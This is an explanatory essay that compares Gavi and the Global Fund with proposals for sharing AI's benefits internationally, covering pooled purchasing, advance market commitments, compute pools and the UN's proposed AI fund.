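# Gavi and the Global Fund as models for international AI benefit sharing

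## What Gavi and the Global Fund do, and why they are proposed as models for AI

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria are international bodies based in Geneva. Both collect money from governments, foundations and companies and spend it on health in countries that could not otherwise afford the products they need: vaccines in Gavi's case, and mainly drugs, tests and mosquito nets in the Global Fund's. Since 2023, researchers and UN bodies have proposed similar institutions for artificial intelligence, and some of these proposals explicitly take one or both funds as a model. In both health and AI, a few firms, mostly in rich countries, make an expensive technology that could benefit people in poor countries, who have little influence over the market. The two funds do rather different things, so how far the comparison holds depends on what each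 one does.

### Origins

In the late 1990s, global investment in immunisation was falling and vaccine coverage had stopped rising. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio that proposes a version of Gavi for computing hardware, attributes much of the problem to how vaccines were bought. Many countries had little leverage over manufacturers, few firms made the vaccines, and some governments lacked the expertise to buy them well. An earlier body, the Children's Vaccine Initiative of 1990, had failed to raise enough money and had clashed with the World Health Organization (WHO). At a meeting in Bellagio in 1999, the parties decided to replace it, and Gavi launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2000. Gavi names WHO, the UN children's agency UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation as its founding partners.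 It started with fewer than 15 experts in UNICEF's Geneva office.

The Global Fund came out of a sharper dispute. In 2000 a year of antiretroviral treatment, the drug combination that keeps HIV in check, cost $10,000, according to *The Global Fund* (2020), a briefing by the advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight. At that price some donors resisted paying for HIV medicines at all. According to Chatham House, opponents wanted the money spent on prevention. They argued that African countries had too few health workers and too little infrastructure to run treatment programmes, and that patients would not keep to the regimen. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, suggested a fund, and the G8 group of large economies discussed the idea in Okinawa in 2000. The African Union and the UN General Assembly took it up in the first half of 2001, the G8 endorsed it that July, and the Global Fund was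 established in January 2002.

The pessimists' predictions have not come true. By 2020, a year of HIV treatment cost $69, and the Global Fund can claim part of the credit for the fall in price. By 2025, according to the fund's *2026 Results Report*, 26.9 million people were receiving treatment in the countries where it invests, about 80% of those living with HIV there.

### Scale and results

Secondary sources disagree about the size of both funds, largely because they copy running totals that go out of date. ITS Rio credits Gavi with preventing 17 million deaths. Gavi's *Headline stats*, updated in October 2026, gives a figure of more than 23 million between 2000 and 2025, with more than 1.3 billion children vaccinated through routine programmes. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2026), a fact sheet from an American health-policy organisation, estimates that Gavi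 has received about $30 billion since 2000. This excludes $12.6 billion for COVAX, the scheme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries. The Global Fund had invested $73.7 billion by 30 June 2026 and reports 72 million lives saved.

Each fund produced its own estimate of lives saved, and neither estimate isolates what the fund achieved by itself. Gavi's is a projection of future deaths averted. The Global Fund's counts lives saved by all the health programmes it supports, which also have other funders. It provides 28% of international financing for HIV, 57% for malaria and 80% for tuberculosis, and countries add their own spending. Results also vary by disease. AIDS deaths fell by 77% between 2002 and 2025 in the countries where the fund invests, and the fund estimates from its models that they would have risen by 98% without prevention or treatment. Malaria deaths fell by only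 27% up to 2024, while the population at risk grew by 48%. Malaria cases rose by 16%, and the fund describes progress as stalled.

### Who governs and who pays

Both bodies are international public-private partnerships, whose boards and funding combine governments, companies, foundations and civil society. Gavi's board has 28 members. Donor governments hold five seats and recipient governments another five. The four founding partners have one seat each, as do civil society, research institutes, vaccine makers in industrialised countries and vaccine makers in developing countries. The remaining members are nine independents and the chief executive, who has no vote. Firms that sell vaccines to Gavi therefore help set its policy. The Global Fund's *Government and Public Donors* says that donor governments hold eight of the fund's 20 voting seats. Its board also includes recipient governments,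 companies, foundations, civil society and people affected by the three diseases.

Private partners play a larger role in governing Gavi and the Global Fund than in financing them. According to the Global Fund's *Replenishment*, governments supply 94% of the fund's money, and companies, foundations and special financing schemes supply the other 6%. Gavi relies more on philanthropy, chiefly the Gates Foundation, but its largest donors also include the British, American and Norwegian governments. Neither organization is therefore a precedent for an AI fund financed mostly by technology companies.

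Both funds raise money through replenishment, a periodic round in which donors pledge a fund's income for the next several years. The Global Fund relied on ad hoc donations until 2005 and now works in three-year cycles, while Gavi works in five-year ones. At the Global Fund, a preparatory meeting first presents donors with an investment case, which estimates the expected number of lives saved and infections averted for a given sum. Donors then announce their pledges at a conference and pay in instalments. Replenishment is meant to make funding predictable. A country can hardly start treating patients if the money may stop next year, and Gavi's *Donor pledges* explains that manufacturers offer better terms when they can see future demand.

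Recent funding rounds have tested that predictability. The Global Fund asked for $18 billion for 2026–2028 and announced a final result of $12.64 billion (Global Fund, 2026). Gavi sought $11.9 billion for 2026–2030, secured pledges of about $9 billion and cut its spending target to $10 billion. According to Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026), the $9 billion includes about $1.6 billion from existing resources, such as investment income and money carried over, and another $1.6 billion that donors moved from a pandemic vaccine pool. That leaves a little under $6 billion of new money. Donor Tracker (2026), which follows aid budgets, also questions how much of the headline sum is new. The United States accounts for the largest gap. Congress appropriated $300 million for Gavi in each of the fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but the Trump administration has withheld it, citing concerns about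 vaccine safety, and the country has lost its seat on Gavi's board.

Donors may also pay less than they pledge. In May 2025 the Global Fund, worried that this would happen, cut $1.43 billion, or 11%, from country budgets in the middle of a grant cycle. The Global Fund's *Annual Financial Report 2025* describes this as its first mid-cycle reduction on that scale.

Recipients pay too. Co-financing is a rule that recipient countries cover part of the cost, with a share that rises as they grow richer. Gavi's version, in force since 2008, works in steps tied to national income per person:

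- Countries that the World Bank classes as low-income pay the equivalent of $0.20 a dose.
- Above that level, but still at or below $1,820 per person, a country starts at $0.20 and its share rises by 15% each year. If vaccine prices stay constant, the payment doubles in about five years.
- Once a country passes $1,820, it has eight years in which its share climbs to the full cost. Gavi's regular support then ends.

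Every country with co-financing obligations to Gavi met them in 2025, except six that had waivers for humanitarian crises. By then, 19 countries had moved off Gavi's financial support. Co-financing payments reached a record $301 million that year, and Gavi expects the five-year total to double in 2026–2030. Gavi's own disbursements are still much larger, recently about $2.7 billion a year. Co-financing mainly gives countries a route out of aid with a known timetable. The Global Fund also requires co-financing, and its board decided in February 2026 to set defined transition timelines for countries and to concentrate grants on the poorest countries with the heaviest burden of disease.

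### Buying products or funding programmes

Gavi mainly obtains products and shapes the market for them. Every five years it decides which vaccines it will offer. It pools the demand of the countries it supports (54 were eligible in 2025) and negotiates with manufacturers on their behalf. The number of firms supplying its vaccines at the required quality rose from 5 in 2001 to 19 in 2025, and Gavi reports that it helped lower the price of the human papillomavirus vaccine from $4.50 a dose in 2015 to $2.90 in 2022. Vaccines account for 62% of its recent support to countries, and strengthening health systems accounts for 23%.

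The Global Fund mainly makes grants for programmes that countries design. It sets each country's allocation using a formula based largely on disease burden and economic capacity. A national committee, the Country Coordinating Mechanism, then brings together the main parties in the country's response to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria and submits a request for the money. The committee also nominates the organisation that will receive and spend the grant, and oversees its work. The Global Fund has no staff outside Geneva, so it pays a contractor in each country to verify the work and advise on key decisions about the grant.

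The two approaches overlap. In 2025 countries ordered $1.02 billion of health products through the Global Fund's own purchasing platform, and the fund disbursed $3.9 billion in total that year. But the difference in emphasis matters for anyone designing an AI institution. Gavi's approach depends on a product that a central body can specify in advance and that many countries want in much the same form, while the Global Fund's depends on national institutions that can write a plan and carry it out.

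### What sharing AI's benefits would mean

AI benefit sharing refers to deliberate efforts to extend AI's gains across borders by sharing resources, access to systems, or money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest account of the idea and distinguishes three motives behind the calls for it.

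One motive for sharing AI's benefits is inclusive growth. AI may help richer countries sooner and more, partly because using it takes devices and an internet connection. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, against around 90% in Europe and the Americas. Another motive is technological self-determination, since countries want to shape the technology instead of depending on foreign systems they have no say in. The last is geopolitical. Governments with leading AI companies may offer access to win partners and markets, or to reward countries that adopt common safety rules. These motives can conflict. Dennis and colleagues point out that a government seeking influence may be attracted by the power to pressure a recipient by threatening its access, which is a danger to those who want self-determination.

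A pooled fund on the health model fits the growth motive best. Global Fund policy forbids public donors to earmark their contributions for particular countries or programmes, so a donor cannot steer the money to its allies. That protects recipients, but it also removes much of the reason for a government with geopolitical aims to contribute. Health donors could accept this rule fairly easily, since a rich country gives up little strategic advantage when it pays for another country's measles vaccines. Sharing advanced AI chips would give up more, and leading states already restrict their export.

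As for what countries might share, Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms:

- **Development resources:** compute (the computing hardware and processing time used to train and run AI models), data, skilled people, and knowledge of training methods.
- **Access to finished systems:** applications, paid connections through which other software can call a model, and models that anyone can download. Lower prices for poorer regions belong here.
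- **Financial proceeds:** a portion of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue that AI generates. In a summary of the paper, Clare, Manning and Dennis mention a multilateral global fund as one channel, and a bond-like scheme that would hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends as another.

Gavi most resembles the sharing of access, since it buys a finished product and supplies it below cost. The Global Fund resembles the sharing of financial proceeds, but only in how it distributes money. Its income comes from donors' budgets, not a levy on drug companies' profits, whereas the AI schemes would draw on the gains from AI itself. Neither fund does much to share the means of production, the form of sharing that best serves self-determination. The closest example is Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, a $1.2 billion instrument outside its main $10 billion programme.

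It is also unclear whether AI needs such help. Dennis and colleagues concede that benefit sharing may prove redundant, because software spreads more easily than physical goods. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. Vaccines did not spread so readily. In 2000 only 3% of low-income countries had introduced the vaccine against Hib, a cause of pneumonia and meningitis, into their national programmes; with Gavi's support, all of them have since done so. If AI keeps getting cheaper unaided, bargaining over price is a weaker reason to copy Gavi than it was to create Gavi. The stronger reason would be that roughly one-third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, so cheaper models do not reach them.

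### The proposals so far

- **July 2023:** Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketched a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it, and cited both Gavi and the Global Fund as precedents.
- **September 2024:** The UN's advisory body on AI called for a global fund that would give countries without compute, data and other essentials a minimum level of access to them.
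- **September 2024 or later:** ITS Rio, in a draft that cites the advisory body's report, proposed an alliance for compute with a board and funding on Gavi's pattern.
- **July 2025:** The UN Secretary-General set out a "Global Fund for AI", hereafter the UN's proposed AI fund, to keep it distinct from the health fund.
- **February 2026:** An Oxford study examined nine funds.

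## Buying AI for poorer countries: the Frontier AI Collaborative and pooled purchasing

Like Gavi, the Frontier AI Collaborative would mainly work to obtain a technology from the companies that make it. Ho and colleagues give it two aims: bringing advanced AI to people whom the market serves badly and, more speculatively, offering countries access as a reward for joining agreements on AI safety. Gavi's experience is mainly relevant to the first aim.

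### What the Collaborative would do

Few societies can afford to develop advanced AI, so most depend on what private firms choose to sell. Ho and colleagues expect this market to fail some of them in three ways. The systems may not suit them, because developers neglect their languages, values or working conditions. Prices may be too high. Access may also be too limited. To protect trade secrets, a firm may let outsiders send requests to its model but not inspect or alter it, so local developers cannot build applications that the firm has no interest in.

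The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes to buy access from leading AI developers, pay them to create more suitable systems, or develop systems itself. It would work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need, set equitable prices, and pay for the training and infrastructure required to use the systems. For example, if several West African health ministries wanted an assistant that answers nurses' questions in Hausa, the Collaborative would combine their demand, pay a developer to improve its model's Hausa, negotiate one price for all of them, and help clinics get connected.

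Ho and colleagues make the comparison with health only in one sentence and two short notes. In the sentence, they suggest that the Collaborative could draw inspiration from Gavi and the Global Fund, and from bodies that hold dangerous technology, such as the international nuclear fuel bank. One note lists the two funds again, and the other mentions Gavi's bulk contracts and advance market commitments. Ho and colleagues propose no board, budget or eligibility rules. They doubt that access alone would do much for development, and that a Collaborative could share dual-use systems safely. Judging whether Gavi's methods would work for AI therefore has to start with Gavi's contracts.

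### How Gavi buys vaccines

Gavi's joint buying is usually called pooled procurement. Gavi forecasts what its countries will need, and UNICEF invites offers from manufacturers and signs the contracts. According to UNICEF USA, a recent deal for malaria vaccine will lower the price to $2.99 a dose and save up to $90 million. In return, the manufacturer gets an advance payment, which Gavi finances through its vaccine bonds.

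Bulk buying works less well when a firm still has to build its factory. Once the firm has spent the money, a large buyer can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose. A firm that foresees this builds a small factory or none, which economists call a hold-up problem. An advance market commitment is meant to solve it with a binding promise, made before firms invest, to subsidise purchases of a product that meets a set standard.

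Gavi's pilot commitment targeted pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and that, by a WHO estimate, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme began in 2009. Gavi's *How it works* sets out the terms:

1. A manufacturer commits to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year, for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the recipient country pay this long-run price, known as the tail price.
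2. The manufacturer receives the same proportion of the $1.5 billion.
3. That money reaches it as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, until its share runs out.

At $3.50 a dose, $1.5 billion subsidises about 430 million doses, or 21% of the two billion needed to meet the full target over ten years. A firm that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, would be entitled to $375 million of the subsidy. It would earn $7.00 on each of its first 107 million doses and up to $3.50 on each of the other 393 million, an average of at most $4.25.

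The second term, which ties the subsidy to promised capacity, matters most. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that under a plain subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, but more slowly.

UNICEF awarded the contracts in five rounds and never reached the full target. By June 2020, manufacturers had committed to supply 1.75 billion doses in total, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, a page that covers all five rounds. Their share of the fund was $1.31 billion, enough to subsidise 375 million doses.

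### What the pneumococcal scheme achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine, and manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimated the commitment's effect by comparing this vaccine with the one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised if pneumococcal coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus pace.

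That is a single comparison between two vaccines, by economists who helped design the scheme. They acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price. But they argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding up its adoption would have justified the scheme.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) accepts that the scheme increased supply but denies that it sped up research, since a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 but was too expensive for poor countries. Kremer and colleagues partly agree on this point. They also describe the vaccine as close to market, and say that a commitment for such a product should mainly expand capacity.

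Capacity did fall short, and MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed introduction in 23 countries. Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers until the end of 2019, had expanded capacity only as much as their contracts required, and those contracts were based on forecasts that were too low. Kremer and colleagues reply that the shortage of rotavirus vaccine was even worse.

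The sharpest dispute is about price. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, and MSF argues that Gavi agreed to $3.50 a dose without knowing the firms' costs. Kremer and colleagues defend a generous price because the harm to children if a firm refuses to take part far outweighs what donors save by paying a little less. In one of their calculations, $3.50 is the better offer if there is even a 4% risk that a firm would refuse $2. Yet they concede that at least one of the firms would probably have accepted less, since both carried on when the price fell to $2.90. MSF therefore seems right that donors overpaid, though nobody could have been sure in 2009. Even so, Gavi's countries paid far less than others, such as lower-income countries in the Americas, which paid $12 or more a dose.

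The largest price cut came in June 2020, when a new competitor, the Serum Institute of India, agreed to supply the vaccine at $2.00. Gavi announced in *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically* (2020) that the scheme had "achieved everything it set out to do". The Serum Institute received 5% of the fund. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that donors moved the remaining money to COVID-19 vaccines two days after the Serum Institute signed.

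A low price has not been enough to persuade many countries to choose a vaccine. Only nine low- and middle-income countries use the cheapest pneumococcal vaccine, according to SECURE PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026).

### Fixing a price for a service that keeps getting cheaper

The pneumococcal contracts could run for ten years because a dose in the last year would work about as well as a dose in the first. The price in new contracts fell by 43% in a decade, from $3.50 to $2.00. Access to AI is a service, and developers change the models and prices every few months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, that cost falls by 43% in under three months.

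Suppose that a Collaborative agrees today to pay $1 for a task that an AI system can do. If the price stays fixed, it will be paying 13 times the going rate after one year and 169 times after two. The exact rate of decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models, cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even the slow end of that range rules out a long contract at a fixed price:

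| Yearly fall in cost | Overpayment after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold (a competition mathematics test, AIME 2024) | 3 times | 10 times |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI, September 2026) | 13 times | 169 times |
| 24.5-fold (another mathematics test, MATH 500) | 25 times | 600 times |

These figures track the price of a fixed level of ability. A buyer that always wants the newest model would pay a different price. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $1.04 per task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 nearly twice as much, according to test results that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. A Collaborative would have to decide whether to buy last year's abilities, which become cheap without its help, or the newest models, which remain expensive and are soon overtaken.

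The hold-up problem is also weaker for AI than for vaccines. Supplying pneumococcal vaccine to poor countries required dedicated production capacity, which firms hesitated to build for customers with little money. AI developers build their general-purpose models for rich customers and would do so without purchase commitments from poorer countries.

### Are open-weight models the generics of AI?

Generic medicines are copies that rival firms may sell once a patent has lapsed, and competition between those firms lowers the price. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, might lower the price of AI in the same way, and they arrive much sooner. The Serum Institute's cheaper vaccine reached Gavi 20 years after the first vaccine of its type went on sale. By contrast, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far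 Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

A country that can wait a few months therefore gets much of what a Collaborative would negotiate for. Its engineers can also retrain a downloaded model, which requires deeper access than closed developers allow. Gavi's purchasing did not give countries similar access to vaccine technology. MSF complains that the pneumococcal scheme included no plan to transfer the technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

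The likeness is weaker on price. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, cost $0.94 per task in the results that Willison quoted, only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so no other company could offer the model for less, and competition may have lowered the price since. But whoever runs the model has to pay for hardware. Storing K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in data centres, and the model would need more memory to answer questions.

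The supply of open models is also less secure than the supply of generics, because patents expire by law but Moonshot can withhold its next model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests a commercial reason for releasing K3, which is that free weights spread the model beyond Moonshot's own computers and help the company compete with American firms. A company that had already overtaken those firms might not release its weights. The gap between open models and the frontier also changes over time. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter analysis, judged that K3 would bring open models the closest they had been to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1.

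### What a buyer could still usefully buy

Open models and falling prices remove most of the case for buying general-purpose AI in bulk. They do less for people whose needs large markets don't serve, and language is the clearest example. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), a UN News report on the Bridgetown AI safety summit, includes a warning that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

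The pneumococcal scheme dealt with a similar mismatch. The vaccine on sale in 2007 covered the strains common in rich countries, and donors wanted versions that also covered those common in poor countries. They specified what an acceptable vaccine had to do, and an independent committee checked each product against those requirements. An AI buyer could do the same for a speech model, for example by requiring that it recognizes Hausa and Haitian Creole with few errors and runs offline on a cheap phone.

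An advance market commitment is useful if nobody yet makes such a product. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. When a product is still far from ready, the promise costs donors little unless a firm succeeds, and they don't have to guess which firm will. But they do have to specify clearly what they want, which is harder for software than for vaccines because developers can tune a model to pass a test and still leave users dissatisfied.

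Kremer and colleagues propose that recipient countries pay part of the price, so that donors do not waste money on a product that meets the specification but nobody wants. This safeguard would suit AI well. They also warn that firms with a nearly finished product will lobby to have the specification written around it. Several small commitments might be safer than one large one. Kremer and colleagues suggest extending such commitments beyond health, for example to agriculture. Limiting how much each firm can receive would also help. Gavi's newer fund for African vaccine production caps each manufacturer at $250 million, according to Gavi's *AVMA and addendum key terms* (2026).

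Hosting and user support are easier to buy. Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough hardware can offer to run it. A joint buyer could invite bids for a reliable service that includes help in local languages. All bidders would offer the same model, so the buyer could compare them on price and quality and replace a provider that performed badly.

A contract could deal with falling prices by setting the price a fixed percentage below the cheapest public offer for the same performance and resetting it every three months. Gavi's contracts allowed some adjustment like this. In 2013, after Gavi guaranteed payment for 80% of the contracted quantities through 2015, Pfizer lowered its tail price and applied the cut to doses still due under its earlier contracts. UNICEF also held back part of the expected demand in its early tenders so that later, cheaper suppliers could compete for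 it. In a paper for its board, Gavi (2020) concluded that such schemes need flexible governance when supply and demand are uncertain.

Indexing the price to the market, however, gives a developer no certainty about its future income, and that certainty is what persuades firms to invest under an advance market commitment. For a product that does not yet exist, a buyer could promise a fixed subsidy in advance and let the long-run price follow the market.

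### Pooling compute instead

Others propose that the joint buyer purchase computing power. ITS Rio sees the cost of computing power as a key barrier for companies in poorer countries, and puts a three-month training run for a large language model at $70 million. Its proposed alliance would set up a Compute Power Fund with money from governments, technology companies and philanthropy, and possibly from bonds like Gavi's. Regional hubs would offer computing power, training and technical expertise, and countries would pay a larger share of the cost as their economies and AI capacities grew.

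Fabro Steibel, ITS Rio's director, explained the idea of a "Gavi for AI" at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened conference, in June 2025. He divided the work between three groups: one to raise and account for the money, one to specify what to buy, and one to decide how to share it (transcript accompanying Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025). He said that Brazil has 0.2% of the world's computing power, but that the aim is access and not every country needs its own hardware.

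Processors are more like vaccines than model access is, because a buyer can specify them, count them and take delivery. But they go out of date. ITS Rio notes that the computing power needed to train a leading model doubles about every six months, or 16-fold in two years. A pool of processors that could just manage one such training run today would then provide only a sixteenth of the computing power needed. The pool would stay useful for longer if its members used it to run and adapt open-weight models.

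The scarcity of chips is a more serious difficulty. Pfizer could sell vaccine to Gavi for $2.90 while the American government paid $137, because a cheap dose for Mali did not use up a dose that an American clinic would have bought. When chips are short, a manufacturer that sells one cheaply to a regional pool loses a full-price sale elsewhere. At the same conference session, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI pointed out that everyone needs more computing power, not only poorer countries. Gavi also has bargaining power that a compute alliance would lack, since by Steibel's account it is responsible for more than a third of vaccine purchases worldwide each year. An alliance would be a minor customer compared with the largest technology companies. It might save money by sharing machines and keeping them busy, but it could hardly expect discounts like Gavi's.

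The idea has since gained political support. On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, the processors that run most AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no budget, no purchaser and no rule for dividing the computing time. Such a rule would be harder to write than Gavi's, because every child needs the same few doses of a vaccine, while a single university or start-up could use an entire pool.

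## Raising the money and deciding who receives it: the UN's proposed AI fund

The UN's proposed AI fund would mostly pay for plans that countries draw up themselves, so it is more like the Global Fund than Gavi. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the proposal in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), a report the General Assembly had requested.

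### What the fund would pay for

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, numbered 0 to 4. In tier 0, electricity and internet connections are unreliable, few people in government or business know much about AI, and most countries have no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries often have a strategy, some basic computing in universities or ministries, and pilot projects in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries build their own leading models. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and try to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Guterres suggests giving it a planned end, with an exit strategy for when it has met its goals.

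Each country would get what he calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", the least it needs to begin using AI usefully and safely. This covers skills, compute, data, models, a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. In practice, it might mean a national AI centre with a small server and a cloud account, where trained staff adapt an open-weight model to local languages and records. Officials could then test AI in public services, and legislators would know more about what they were regulating.

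Private investors are unlikely to pay for this because returns in tiers 0 and 1 are too low. Filling that gap is a better reason for the fund than buying model access in bulk, since access is getting cheaper anyway.

The proposal is less clear about who would qualify. Gavi can look up a country's income per person, but the proposal describes its tiers without numerical thresholds, so a country with a decent university computing cluster and no AI strategy might or might not qualify. The proposal also lacks a formula like the Global Fund's for dividing the money. Guterres expects the minimum capacity to be of similar scale everywhere at first, which would give a small island state nearly as much as a country of 100 million people. That may be reasonable for setting up a national centre, but not for teaching digital skills to the whole population.

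Guterres counts 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that recent funding announcements might miss. The fund would not necessarily serve exactly these countries, but if it split its money equally among them, each would get about $21 million from a $1 billion fund and $63 million from a $3 billion one, or roughly $5 million to $16 million a year over four years. Even $63 million is less than the $70 million that ITS Rio gives as the cost of one training run for a large language model, but it would pay for a modest national centre. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, reports that Rwanda and the Gates Foundation pledged $7.5 million for an AI hub for health, farming and education.

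### Where the money would come from

Guterres wants governments and philanthropies to provide the core funding through voluntary contributions. He also suggests that a consortium of large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", a term he does not define. Raising $1 billion this way would require $10 trillion of such transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one.

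He points to two precedents: the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency, and the universal service funds that pay for telephone and internet access in places that companies neglect. Governments impose the charges in both cases, whereas a technology company could leave a voluntary scheme after a bad year, or never join and let its rivals pay. Even with government backing, the airline charge took almost two decades to raise $2.5 billion.

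Another suggestion is to cancel part of a country's debt if it spends an equivalent sum from its own budget on AI. Velasco and colleagues warn that large AI investments can divert money from health, education and basic infrastructure, where returns may be more predictable.

### The Global Fund's grant cycle, applied to AI

Once a country's coordinating committee has submitted its request, a panel of independent experts reviews it for the Global Fund. Payment then follows the rule of performance-based funding: the fund pays in stages, as the country reaches agreed results. An independent inspector general investigates misuse. Guterres would copy most of this:

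| Part of the cycle | Global Fund | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | National committee designs the programme | Similar committee draws up an AI capacity plan with the authorities |
| Review | Independent health, development and finance experts | Independent panel with AI expertise |
| Payment | Depends on targets and proper use of the money | Depends on AI capacity milestones |
| Governance | Board that includes donors, recipients, companies and affected communities | Board with balanced representation |
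| Investigation | Monitoring on the ground and an inspector general | No inspector general listed |

The lack of an inspector general is a serious gap, since the fund would work mainly in countries with weak institutions. Guterres does call for independent evaluation and for public records of contributions and decisions. But he would have the fund report its spending only in aggregate, so outsiders would find it hard to trace one country's grant. He is also inconsistent about who would be in charge. In the main proposal, a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and "other stakeholders" guides operations, and recipients are only some of those other stakeholders.

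Velasco and colleagues give a more detailed timetable for staged payment. A country would present an investment case and, if independent reviewers approved it, receive money for 12 months. During that year it would start work and measure its baseline. After a review at month 12, the activities or indicators could change, and the country would receive the next payment if it had made enough progress. A two-year programme would therefore have one formal chance to correct a mistake.

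### What could replace deaths averted?

A fund that pays in stages needs results it can tie the payments to. In health, clinical trials have shown that antiretroviral drugs keep people with HIV alive, so the Global Fund can count patients on treatment and estimate how many deaths it has helped prevent. The estimate is rough, but it measures something everyone values, and donors can compare it across countries.

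AI capacity has no such measure. Velasco and colleagues suggest indicators such as the share of the workforce in AI jobs, how heavily people use the computing equipment, and the proportion of datasets that are secure and easy to reuse. Guterres mentions minimum computing infrastructure, the number of AI professionals trained and the adoption of a national strategy. These all measure activity, which may not benefit the country, since heavily used equipment may be doing nothing useful and trained engineers may emigrate.

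National AI strategies are an especially weak target. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had none, so a fund could report rapid progress by paying consultants to write them. But Guterres notes that many countries with strategies have no clear plan for carrying them out. He cites a German government course as an example of successful training. Over 87% of its graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", but that figure doesn't show whether anyone's life improved.

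A better approach would be to measure results in the sector where a country uses AI. If a country spends its grant on an AI assistant for nurses, evaluators could introduce the tool in some clinics a year before others and compare how often nurses reach the right diagnosis. A country that uses AI in farming might measure harvests. However, the fund could not combine such different results into one total, so it could not promise donors that a given sum would save a given number of lives, as the Global Fund does before each replenishment. That would make the fund harder to hold to account and probably harder to raise money for.

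Paying by results can also distort priorities. Velasco and colleagues report that donor-chosen indicators for the Global Fund's programme in Liberia displaced local health targets. Tier 0 countries, which have the fewest staff and the least reliable electricity, are the most likely to miss a milestone and lose the next payment. Guterres seems aware of this, since he also recommends giving them ordinary grants so that they can plan for the long term. A sensible compromise would guarantee salaries and basic running costs and tie only the money for expansion to results.

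### Vaccine bonds and AI bonds

Gavi's vaccine bonds let it spend donors' money before the donors have paid it. Governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turns these pledges into bonds and sells them to investors, and Gavi receives the proceeds immediately. The donors' payments repay the bondholders as they arrive. Guterres credits the bonds with nearly doubling Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years. He proposes "AI development bonds" on the same model, especially for large investments such as data centres.

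Suppose donors pledge $100 million a year for 20 years, $2 billion in all. If investors want a return of 4% a year, those pledges are worth about $1.36 billion today, before fees:

$$100 \times \frac{1-1.04^{-20}}{0.04} \approx 1{,}359 \text{ million dollars}$$

The remaining $640 million or so is the cost of having the money early. For vaccines, that can be a good bargain, because a child who misses a vaccine this year may die before next year's money arrives. An early dose also protects the child for years.

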